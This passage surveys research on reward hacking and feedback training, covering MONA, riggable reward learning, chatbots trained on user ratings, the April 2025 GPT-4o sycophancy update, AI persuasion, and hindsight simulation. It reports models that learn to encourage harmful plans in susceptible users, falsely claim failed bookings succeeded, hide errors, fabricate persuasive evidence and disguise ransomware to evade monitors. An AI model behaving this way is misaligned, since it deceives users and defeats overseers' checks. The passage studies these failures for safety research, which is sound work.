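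Filan raised a related argument of Ngo's in the 2025 interview. An AI system writes the first paragraph of a book, and the approver imagines the rest. If the approver pictures a bestseller and doesn't realise that the finished book would be propaganda for AI, they will approve of a paragraph that sets up the propaganda. The imagined book has in effect fooled the approver, and one-step training then teaches the agent to write such paragraphs.

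Lindner accepted that a policy of this kind could earn the highest approval even under MONA. He thought training was much less likely to find it, because the approver would have to prefer each step towards it over the ordinary alternatives. Early steps of a reward hack usually look strange or pointless. For example, someone who wants a box in a hole would see no reason to block a camera.

Filan replied that an approver's incomplete knowledge can be a problem. An approver who doesn't foresee the high reward has no reason to approve of preparing for it, and one who sees that the reward comes from a hack will reject it. MONA fails when the approver foresees the good result but not the bad way of reaching it. For example, an AI system might set up a company and give it a profit target. The approver could correctly predict that the company will meet the target without knowing that it will do so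 dishonestly.

Lindner agreed that this could happen, particularly with prediction markets, but expected it to be less common than the other two cases. The frozen-model experiment supports Filan's concern, because its approval signal measured a good result without showing how the model had achieved it. In the main experiments, the approver either missed the later benefit or slightly disliked the preparation. These experiments don't show how often an experienced human approver would be in the dangerous position in between.

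### Good plans that nobody foresees

MONA can also prevent an agent from learning a good plan that the overseer doesn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move, played by AlphaGo, looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. The researchers think a MONA agent would have found it difficult or impossible to learn this move, because people didn't foresee its benefits.

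In Go this is only a disadvantage, since the rules define winning exactly. When a task's reward is imperfect, the overseer may not be able to tell whether an incomprehensible plan is brilliant or exploits a flaw in the reward.

Filan, who follows computer Go, thought the example exaggerated how much would be lost. Commentators found the move unusual but did not dismiss it, and Lee thought about it for a long time. Some opening moves that programs later discovered look bad at first but often make sense to people who look about ten moves ahead, in a game that typically lasts about 200. Lindner agreed that a team of experts who debated each move might approve many of these moves.

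Filan suggested an experiment to measure how much performance is lost by using MONA. Researchers could train a Go program with MONA, using approval from another program that plays about as well as a strong amateur, and see how much better than its overseer it becomes. Lindner liked the idea but did not announce any plans to try it.

He expected MONA to allow performance well above human level because people can often judge ideas they could not have had themselves. As a research supervisor, he sometimes sees an excellent proposal that would never have occurred to him. He did not claim that MONA could match ordinary learning with a perfect reward.

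The three experiments cannot show how much MONA reduces performance, because all of them used flawed rewards. In the coding task, MONA even performed better on the true goal. A fair test would need a task in which the best strategies are honest but hard for the overseer to understand.

### How much counts as one step

Rice's concern about what counts as one action applies to MONA too. If a step is a week's work, the agent can plan and complete an elaborate deception within that step, and MONA offers no protection against it.

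Many tasks have an obvious unit to treat as one step, such as a reply in a conversation or a request to a website. Farquhar and colleagues recommend keeping steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and with a safe margin below the size the agent would need to do something unacceptably dangerous. This may allow long steps for a weak agent, but the limit might be very short for one far more capable than people, and nobody knows in advance where it would be.

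In a version of the camera task with four boxes, the researchers varied how many boxes the agent needed to block the camera's view. The more boxes the hack required, the further ahead the agent could look without learning the hack. A designer can't rely on this without knowing how many steps the easiest hack takes, so the researchers advise estimating that number cautiously.

Short steps also have disadvantages, because the overseer has to give more ratings and predict more of the remaining task for each one. Lindner suggested choosing the longest step in which the system couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't undo. For instance, a research agent might work for an hour before someone judges its approach, instead of working for a day and getting a score for the result. Better tools for checking the agent's work would allow longer steps.

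Chatbot training that treats each answer as one action already resembles MONA in this respect. The choice of what counts as a step matters more when developers train agents on long tasks.

### Whether current systems need it

When Farquhar and colleagues published MONA in early 2025, they thought it was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time. They believed developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm, and recommended trying better monitoring first. They made an exception for safety properties so important that even rare, hidden failures would be unacceptable.

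They also warned against using a monitor's verdicts as a reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, since the agent may learn to evade the monitor, as one agent did with Uesato and colleagues' tampering detector. In Farquhar and colleagues' example, a money-making agent sends ransomware and, after training against a scanner, disguises the ransomware instead of giving up the attack. They compare this to treating bacteria with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant ones alive. A MONA agent has no reason to disguise the ransomware unless the overseer approves of the disguise itself.

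None of the three main experiments involved several agents working together. Farquhar and colleagues tried to study such cooperation in a series of auctions between two agents. They expected ordinary learners to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA agents to compete normally. The ordinary learners experimented with ways to share their price limits, some of them hidden in the bids, and briefly earned more. But they then went back to bidding up to their limits, as the MONA agents did, so there was no lasting collusion for MONA to prevent.

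## Chatbots trained on their users' ratings

ChatGPT and similar products let users mark a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A company that trains its chatbot on these marks gets a lot of approval feedback almost for free. But the person judging the chatbot has just been talking to it, so it can earn a good mark by flattering or misleading them, and even MONA does not prevent this.

### Choosing whom to ask

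An agent that learns what people want while it acts can sometimes influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent for career advice and adopts the answer as its goal. Banking is the easier career, so a child who wants to be a banker can expect 10 points, compared with 1 for a child who wants to be a doctor.

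The paper defines a learning process as a rule that gives each possible reward function R a probability after a complete history h of actions and observations. The process is uninfluenceable if the environment μ alone determines how likely each R is, so that the agent's history is only evidence about which environment it is in:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

The sum runs over the possible environments. A weaker condition, called unriggable, requires only that the agent's behaviour cannot change which reward function it ends up with on average. If its behaviour can change this average, the process is riggable. In the example, the type of process depends on what the child expects the parents to answer:

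| Expected answers | Effect of choosing a parent | Type of process |
|---|---|---|
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", equally likely | Only reveals the answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent equally likely to give either answer, independently | Can change the answer, but not the average | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Decides the answer | Riggable |

In the last case, the child asks its mother because her answer leads to more points. It would ask her even if doing so lost it 1 point in either career, since it would still get 10 − 1 = 9 points, compared with 1 for asking its father. Yet asking her is the worse choice under both reward functions. A child who wanted to be a banker all along would get 9 instead of 10, and one who wanted to be a doctor would get 0 instead of 1. Setting the discount factor to 0 would not change the child's choice, because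 it makes only one decision.

An agent can also gain by not asking. In a grid version of the example, both parents would say "doctor", but an agent that has asked neither gives each career half the weight. It goes straight to the banker's money and expects 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 points, where 0.1 is the penalty for one move. By the doctor's standard, it gets −0.1.

Even an unriggable process can go wrong if the agent can influence it. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent can choose beforehand to be rewarded when its opponent wins. Whether or not it does, white and black are equally likely to be the side whose win is rewarded, but the agent benefits from choosing its opponent because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

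Armstrong and colleagues propose that the agent learn from the answer it would have received under some fixed behaviour. For example, its goal could be whatever someone would have written in a letter if the agent had never been switched on. The agent could still forge a letter, but it would learn nothing about the original from the forgery. To apply this to a chatbot, a developer would have to know what users would think of a reply if the chatbot had not influenced them. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, as a company does when it keeps retraining a chatbot on new ratings.

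### Two per cent of users

The child in this example knows how its goal will be chosen and plans accordingly, but a chatbot doesn't need to plan, because training reinforces whatever behavior earns good ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether this could lead to manipulation. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training, on ratings from simulated users.

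Another language model played each user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In every round, the researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. They then trained the chatbot with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), an algorithm that made it more likely to write replies like the thumbs-up examples and less likely to write ones like the thumbs-down examples. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

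| Situation | Chatbot replies | Learned behaviour | When it pays off |
|---|---|---|---|
| User wants to do something harmful | 1 | Encourages the user | Immediately |
| User hints at a political opinion | 1 | Agrees, however extreme the opinion | Immediately |
| Booking tool fails, unseen by the user | 2 | Claims success, or talks the user out of booking | Immediately, for the false claim |
| User is unsure about trying something harmful | 2 | Leaves out the risks | After the user has tried it |

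Only the last behaviour clearly depends on optimisation over several turns, since the others could earn a high rating for a single reply. The simulated users enjoyed the harmful activity and gave higher ratings afterwards. Because the researchers scored the conversation as a whole, those ratings also reinforced the earlier advice. Training on each reply's own rating would have done less to reinforce hiding the risks, unless the user also liked hearing that there were none.

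In exploratory runs with conversations of up to 10 steps, harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. Williams and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, so the result is not good evidence that longer horizons are safe.

At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. The researchers then changed the first situation so that only some users, the susceptible ones, did so, and gave the chatbot a short profile of each user. The susceptible users' profiles implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the other users' profiles implied that they were independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

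Such a small group can matter because the chatbot can treat its members differently. Suppose encouragement raises the ratings given by the susceptible 2 per cent of users by 3 points and lowers everyone else's by 3. Encouraging everyone would lower the chatbot's average rating by 2.88 points, but encouraging only the susceptible users would raise it by 0.06. The gain is tiny, but training rewards it, and most users never see the harmful replies.

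The chatbot could identify susceptible users even when their profiles didn't mention gullibility. In one variant, half the users were susceptible and the two groups' profiles differed only in favourite colour. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red. In another variant, the chatbot had no profiles and the opening messages revealed little about the users. It struggled to tell the groups apart in one turn but had no trouble in two. A longer conversation can therefore help a chatbot find susceptible users even if the harmful reply is rewarded immediately.

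### Safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues first mixed standard safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, even when these examples made up 75 per cent of the data.

They also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but it backfired in the booking task. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead raised doubts about whether the user should make the trip. When users wanted to do something harmful or hinted at political opinions, the filter recognised most of the bad replies, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that got through.

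Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the chatbot scored no worse than before. Adding safety examples improved its scores in some cases without making it much less harmful, so a developer who relied on these tests could have concluded that the problem was solved.

The researchers also asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, but caution that the written reasoning may not reflect how the chatbot reached its reply.

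The experiments involved no real users, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the situations were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. The results also come from small models from 2024, including Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The results show that training on ratings can lead a model to discover manipulation and can reinforce it, but not how many real users would rate it highly.

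### Raters' errors before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people judged the outputs of two language models. One answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The researchers trained both to maximise stand-ins for human approval. For the questions, they used two reward models, one fitted to people's ratings of such arguments and the other to general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they rewarded passing two simple tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs that way.

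The researchers then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. The participants had 3 minutes for each answer and 10 for each program.

| Task and training signal | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific ratings | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
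| Questions, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training made people more likely to approve of the outputs but hardly made the outputs more correct. With the task-specific ratings, the readers did worse than chance after training. The readers used the full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs, so the results were not simply due to less effort.

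After training, the model's wrong answers came with more convincing fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the student wrote. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect misleading programs from the model's internal activity. Their method worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on their own model.

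However, a later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs in the code used to train these models. The code cut the passages so short that roughly 86 to 88 per cent of examples no longer had enough information to determine the right answer. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to persuade.

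Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general preferences. When they used a newer model and made the setup slightly more realistic, the reward hacking disappeared, but the model still learned little useful. When they also fixed the bugs, training appeared to greatly improve the model's correctness. They did not rerun the other two versions, but found that about 35 per cent of the programming prompts had also been cut short.

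The original error rates still describe how people judged those outputs, but they are weak evidence that ordinary training on human preferences has this effect. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that such training gives models an incentive to mislead, but their result suggests that the incentive matters less when the model can earn approval by answering correctly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

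On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this signal and other changes, including better use of memory and newer data, together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. OpenAI had seen memory make the problem worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

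Several changes can cause a problem together even if each seems harmless alone. Suppose the original reward favours an honest reply over a flattering one by 0.3 points, and each of two changes adds 0.2 points to the flattering reply. Either change alone leaves the honest reply ahead by 0.1, but both together put the flattering reply ahead by 0.1, and training starts to favour it. OpenAI said each of its changes had looked beneficial individually, but it did not publish measurements that would separate the effect of the thumbs data from the effects of the other changes.

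The tests before release didn't catch the problem. OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users, and later called that the wrong decision. The user trial counted thumbs-up marks, and training had used similar evidence. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model can look better in such a trial.

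By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see there was a problem. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

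OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also announced changes to training and to the model's standing instructions to reduce sycophancy. A few days later, the company said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers' impressions and to block a release over behaviour problems even if users seemed to like the model. These changes address the failure to notice the problem, but neither statement measures how much they reduced flattery.

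### How easily AI can change people's minds

More recent models are very good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI system, and rated it again.

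The AI systems changed people's opinions by 8.2 percentage points more than ordinary participants did. They beat the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6 points and elite competitive debaters by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared in advance, and they could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. After eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI, the returning debaters were still 4.1 points behind.

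The AI's advantage seems to come largely from how much information it can provide. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, the average number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters.

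Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05). Raters who rely on this sense may therefore often fail to notice when a chatbot misleads them.

In the last experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 6.6 pence.

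Among people the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. But chatbot users often rate a reply soon after reading it, so a temporary effect can still influence training.

These experiments don't directly measure flattery. The researchers told the AI to persuade people, and the participants judged political positions or a charity, not the AI's own work. But Hackenburg and colleagues list human auditors of AI systems among the people whose judgement a persuasive system might influence.

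### One-step learning and flattery

MONA relies on its overseer to think ahead, but a user who gives a thumbs-up because a reply was pleasant may not do so. Suppose someone asks about a weak business plan, with these invented ratings:

| Reply | User's rating now | User's rating a month later | Far-sighted adviser's rating now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises the plan | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Explains the main flaw | 6 | 8 | 8 |

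A chatbot that learns only from the user's immediate rating praises the plan, because the user rates praise 9 and criticism 6. Looking further ahead would lead it to criticize the plan, because the two user ratings add up to 14 for criticism and 11 for praise. But a chatbot that looks further ahead also has more reason to manipulate the user over several conversations, for example by making them dependent on it. If it learns from the adviser's ratings instead, it explains the flaw while looking only one step ahead, without this extra incentive to manipulate.

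The adviser has to resist flattery too. A reply can mislead an expert if it contains a false claim that they don't have time to check. Decoupled approval does not solve this, because the rater still has to read the reply they rate, which may flatter them.

Using paid raters instead of users would remove some of a model's opportunities to target individuals. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its reply, so it can't tailor its flattery to that person. It could still learn flattery that works on most raters. Showing raters what happened after the advice might also help, since a user who arrives at a hotel will discover whether the booking exists.

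Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests ways to reduce the problem, though there is limited evidence that they work against flattery. OpenAI's account implies that user ratings are safer when combined with other signals, provided that a stronger signal penalises sycophancy. Chandna and colleagues' corrected experiment supports giving the model enough information to answer correctly, so that it can earn approval honestly, although a model with all the facts might still flatter a user who doesn't want to hear them.

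Shorter and slower replies made the AI less persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, but shortening replies may not prevent flattery, since a phrase like "you're absolutely right" is already short. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people a chatbot is meant to persuade them also reduces its effect, even though 95.7 per cent of its claims passed the study's accuracy threshold. Such a warning may be harder to write for a chatbot that learned flattery from users' ratings, because its developer may not know that it flatters.

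## Hindsight simulation: feedback given after the outcome is seen

A customer who rates a chatbot's shopping advice at the end of the conversation has not yet used the product. The rating therefore depends on how the customer expects the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced that expectation. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that training on such ratings rewards a chatbot for making people too optimistic. In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, the rater sees the simulated outcome of the advice before giving feedback.

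### Foresight value and hindsight value

The paper judges advice by the user's utility, which is the discounted sum of the rewards the user collects after the conversation. Nobody knows this sum when the conversation ends, so a rater has to estimate it from beliefs about the world. The paper defines two estimates:

foresight value = Σ b(s) · EU(s)

hindsight value = Σ w(s) · EU(s)

The sums run over the possible states of the world, and EU(s) is the utility the user can expect in state s, given how they will act. In the foresight value, b(s) is the probability the user assigns to s after the conversation. In the hindsight value, w(s) is the probability of s according to a world model, a program that predicts consequences.

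Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. A set that has it is worth 1 to them, a set that lacks it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. The chatbot claims that a cheap set has 8K, and the customer becomes 95 per cent sure of it. The foresight value of buying the set is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. If the world model puts the chance that the set has 8K at 10 per cent, the hindsight value is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. An honest answer that leads the customer to buy nothing has a value of 0, which is lower than the false claim's foresight value but higher than its hindsight value.

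The false claim changes b(s), but a designer can keep it from changing w(s) by leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. The advice then affects the hindsight value only through what the customer does. Liang and colleagues argue that even the chatbot's own model can serve as the world model, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. The chatbot therefore gains nothing by distorting those errors, but it could still learn to recommend products that the simulation overrates.

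The paper's theorem is about how much of the future the rater has to see. It assumes that rewards lie between a minimum and a maximum, that γ is below 1, and that the rater compares two outcomes using the logistic formula from the work on clips. If the rater sees N steps after the conversation, the unseen remainder can change the difference between the two totals by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ · (maximum reward − minimum reward) / (1 − γ).

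With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, this is about 6.3 for N = 10 and 0.09 for N = 50. If the rater sees far enough ahead, their choices come arbitrarily close to those of someone who saw the whole future. The theorem assumes that what the rater sees is accurate.

### Advice, purchase, outcome, rating

In the main experiments, a chatbot advises customers of an online shop. Each customer requires one feature, such as 8K resolution, and chooses among three products. The chatbot can see the price and eight features of every product, although some entries are marked "not specified". The customer has to ask the chatbot for this information.

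The training data come from simulated customers. After the conversation, a language model playing the customer buys one of the products or nothing. The world model then reveals whether the purchase has the required feature, and the customer compares the service with that of a second shop and picks the better one. For the comparison condition, Liang and colleagues left out the reveal, so the customer chose based on the conversation alone.

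An earlier workshop version of *RLHS* points out that delaying the feedback would also give people hindsight. But a developer would then have to let real customers buy the wrong television before it could learn from their complaints. Liang and colleagues cite the practical and ethical difficulties of exposing people to such consequences. Simulation also avoids the wait, which could last months for advice about which course to take.

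The researchers trained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small language models, on 10,000 comparisons per task. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as both the simulated customer and the world model. The researchers used PPO, which needs a reward model, and DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons.

### Satisfaction and utility

To measure true utility, Liang and colleagues gave a customer 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For a suitable purchase, the score was the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid. If the customer needs 8K and the two televisions that have it cost $1,438 and $1,860, the cheaper one scores 1 and the other 0.77. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction also converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

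| Algorithm | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Training on immediate feedback left customers almost perfectly satisfied, but they would have done better to leave the shop without buying anything. Training on hindsight made the advice useful, though its score of 0.18 was still far below the maximum of 1. The smaller world model gave most of the benefit even though it simulated outcomes less accurately. The pattern was the same for restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses.

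*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, examined what the chatbots trained on immediate feedback had learned. Its title borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. The researchers tested Llama-3-8B on products whose required feature was present, absent or unspecified. This training raised the share of false assurances from 11.8 to 67.9 per cent when the feature was absent, and the share of unfounded ones from 20.9 to 84.5 per cent when it was unspecified. The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They found that it had mostly stopped reporting those beliefs, rather than become confused about the products.

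True but misleading statements also did more damage after training. Each conversation containing one was associated with a utility loss of 0.89, compared with 0.49 before training. The paper's main experiments do not include a chatbot trained on hindsight feedback, so they add detail about the problem but do not test the remedy further.

### The human study

Liang and colleagues then asked 200 people to shop with a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained by DPO. Half used the version trained on immediate feedback and half the version trained on hindsight. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after making their choice. Buyers then learned whether the product had the required feature, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product, which counted as regret.

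| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings hardly differ, so a company looking only at those would have no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. The differences in the other rows are large and very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.00005 or less). But the study used only ten shopping scenarios, with answers the chatbots had generated in advance, and nobody spent their own money, so the evidence is good for these conversations but weaker for shopping in general.

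The chatbots had learned from simulated customers, so the researchers also checked the simulation against people. In all ten scenarios, the simulated customer preferred the same shop as a majority of 30 participants. That is encouraging, but a simulation that agreed with the majority in only 90 per cent of scenarios would still have about a one-in-three chance of matching it in all ten.

Training on shopping advice also changed Llama-3-8B's scores on unrelated tests. On TrustLLM, a collection of tests of trustworthiness, its average accuracy on tests of hallucination (making things up) was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training with immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight feedback. It refused 62 per cent of requests for private information before training, 58 per cent after immediate feedback and 71 per cent after hindsight feedback. A measure of how far its answers shifted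 to suit the user's preferences changed much less, from 0.685 before training to 0.700 after immediate feedback and 0.667 after hindsight feedback. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores.

### The dishwasher nobody mentioned

Hindsight helps only with the outcomes the rater sees. In one test, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $770 and $950. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback said only the $950 model had adjustable racks, and the customer bought it.

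The racks were adjustable, so the customer had no cause for complaint. In this form of training, which the paper calls partial hindsight, a customer learns only about the product they bought, so this customer would not have found out about the cheaper machine. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that partial hindsight may still encourage a chatbot to conceal information. They also tested oracle hindsight, in which the rater learns about every product, although real customers rarely learn that much about products they didn't buy. With oracle hindsight, satisfaction and utility rose together.

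*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what training rewards when raters see only part of what happened. In its main example, an agent installs software and can suppress the error messages. Suppose the installation fails half the time, and that a success is worth 6 to the user, a failure with a visible error −2, and a hidden failure −3. Showing errors is then worth an average of 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 2 = 2 to the user, and hiding them is worth 1.5.

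But a user who sees no message can't tell a hidden failure from an installation that the agent never attempted, which is worth 0. If the user thinks a hidden failure has probability p, the average rating for hiding errors is 3 − 1.5p. Training therefore favours hiding errors unless the user puts p above two-thirds.

Lang and colleagues prove that when the true state fully determines what the rater sees, any suboptimal policy rated above an optimal one must do at least one of two things. It may make raters overestimate its results more than the optimal policy would, which the paper calls deceptive inflation. Or it may give up real value so that raters underestimate its results less, which the paper calls overjustification. For example, a student overjustifies by spending a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next week's.

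### The objection to hindsight

In the MONA paper, Farquhar and colleagues disagree with RLHS about whether hacking or flattery is the greater danger. Outcome-based approval brought hacking back in their loan experiment, so they would keep foresight feedback for very capable systems and address flattery in other ways, such as giving raters better help.

The simulated customer in RLHS has the same role as the frozen model in the loan task. It reads the chatbot's text and makes a decision, and the result determines the feedback. In both tasks, training therefore rewards text that steers the decision. This was beneficial in the shop because the outcome measured what the customer needed, but the outcome in the loan task rewarded the use of nationality.

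The experiments in *RLHS* also don't compare hindsight with the kind of foresight Farquhar and colleagues have in mind. The customer who gave immediate feedback knew only what the chatbot said about the products. An overseer with the product list could have rejected the claim about 8K without waiting for a purchase.

### When each danger is larger

An adviser program might recommend a fund to a client and, a year later, write the statement from which the client learns how the fund did. The ratings are invented.

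| Behaviour | Client's rating at once | Client's rating after the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Sound fund, accurate statement | 6 | 8 |
| Risky fund with a big promise, accurate statement | 9 | 2 |
| Risky fund with a big promise, statement that hides the loss | 9 | 9 |

Immediate feedback rewards the big promise but gives the program no reason to falsify the statement. Hindsight feedback removes the reward for the promise alone, so the best choice becomes making the promise and then falsifying the statement. One-step learning would not prevent this, because the rating of the recommendation already includes the effect of the later statement.

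If someone else writes the statement, the agent can mislead only through its promise, so hindsight is the better signal. This is true of the shopping chatbot, which gives advice in one conversation and can't change the label on the box, where the customer soon finds out whether the television has 8K. Hindsight loses this advantage as an agent controls more of the steps between its advice and the rating, because it can affect the evidence at each step. An agent that runs a business for months and writes its own reports has many chances to do so.

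Some outcomes, such as those of career or pension advice, appear too late to be useful as feedback. A simulation can replace them, but it is also a forecast, made by a model instead of the user. The adviser's persuasion can't affect this forecast if the designer keeps the conversation out of the model's input. The main concern is then the forecast's accuracy.

Several projects from 2026 work on that accuracy. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) describes a method that simulates a conversation with a user, compares it with the real one and revises the description of the user accordingly. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) uses 4,000 real conversations to test whether simulated users criticise an assistant at the same points as real users did. The claim in the title of *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*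 (2026), if correct, would limit how far simulated raters can replace people.

A simulator can also learn to exploit its reward. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a language model to simulate environments, reports that when another model judged the simulations, the simulator learned to raise its reward by praising its own output. The paper therefore bases part of the reward on a rule-based check that a judge's biases cannot affect.

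### A direct comparison

To compare the two dangers, researchers would need a task in which both can occur. They could simulate the fund adviser over several quarters and hide the client's true balance from everyone who gives feedback. One group of programs would learn from the client's immediate ratings, a second from an expert who can check the fund's records but doesn't see results, and a third from ratings given after the statement. Half the programs in each group would write the statement themselves, and an independent bookkeeper would write it for the other half. Training each version both one step at a time and over the whole episode would show how much one-step learning protects against each danger.

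Luck would affect the comparison unless each program ran in the same market. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) has a suitable technique for a simulated business, which replays the early days to restore a chosen morning, then runs four continuations with the same history and the same future random events. The paper also notes that learning from delayed results can be difficult. If only 5 per cent of continuations succeed, all four will fail about 81 per cent of the time, and a learner trained only on success or failure then has nothing to compare.

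Liang and colleagues' argument implies that hindsight feedback would lead to higher true balances than the client's immediate ratings when the bookkeeper writes the statement. Farquhar and colleagues' argument implies that this advantage would shrink or reverse when the program writes the statement. The expert's group matters most for choosing between the methods. If the expert catches the false promises and still approves most of the good investments, there would be little reason to accept the risks of hindsight feedback. If the expert rejects many good investments, developers would have to weigh that loss against the risk of falsified statements.

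## Step-by-step approval of mathematical reasoning

A school mathematics problem has a known answer, so a program can check the model's final answer. A person can also judge each line of the working. Researchers have therefore used mathematics to compare two ways of training language models. Outcome supervision gives feedback on whether the final answer is right, and process supervision on whether each reasoning step is right. In reinforcement learning terms, each line the model writes is an action, and the state is the problem plus the lines written so far.

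A step label resembles approval because a person judges each action without waiting for the result. But approval also depends on where the action leads, which a "correct" label may not reflect. For example, a line that restates the question is correct even if the model writes it ten times, though repeating it does not advance the solution.

### Right answers from wrong working

Jonathan Uesato, who had led the work on decoupled approval, later worked with Kushman and other colleagues on an early comparison of the two kinds of supervision, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong, and how often people found a mistake in the working when the answer was right. For example, one model correctly worked out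 that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, but its reasoning included the statement that there are "2 days in a day".

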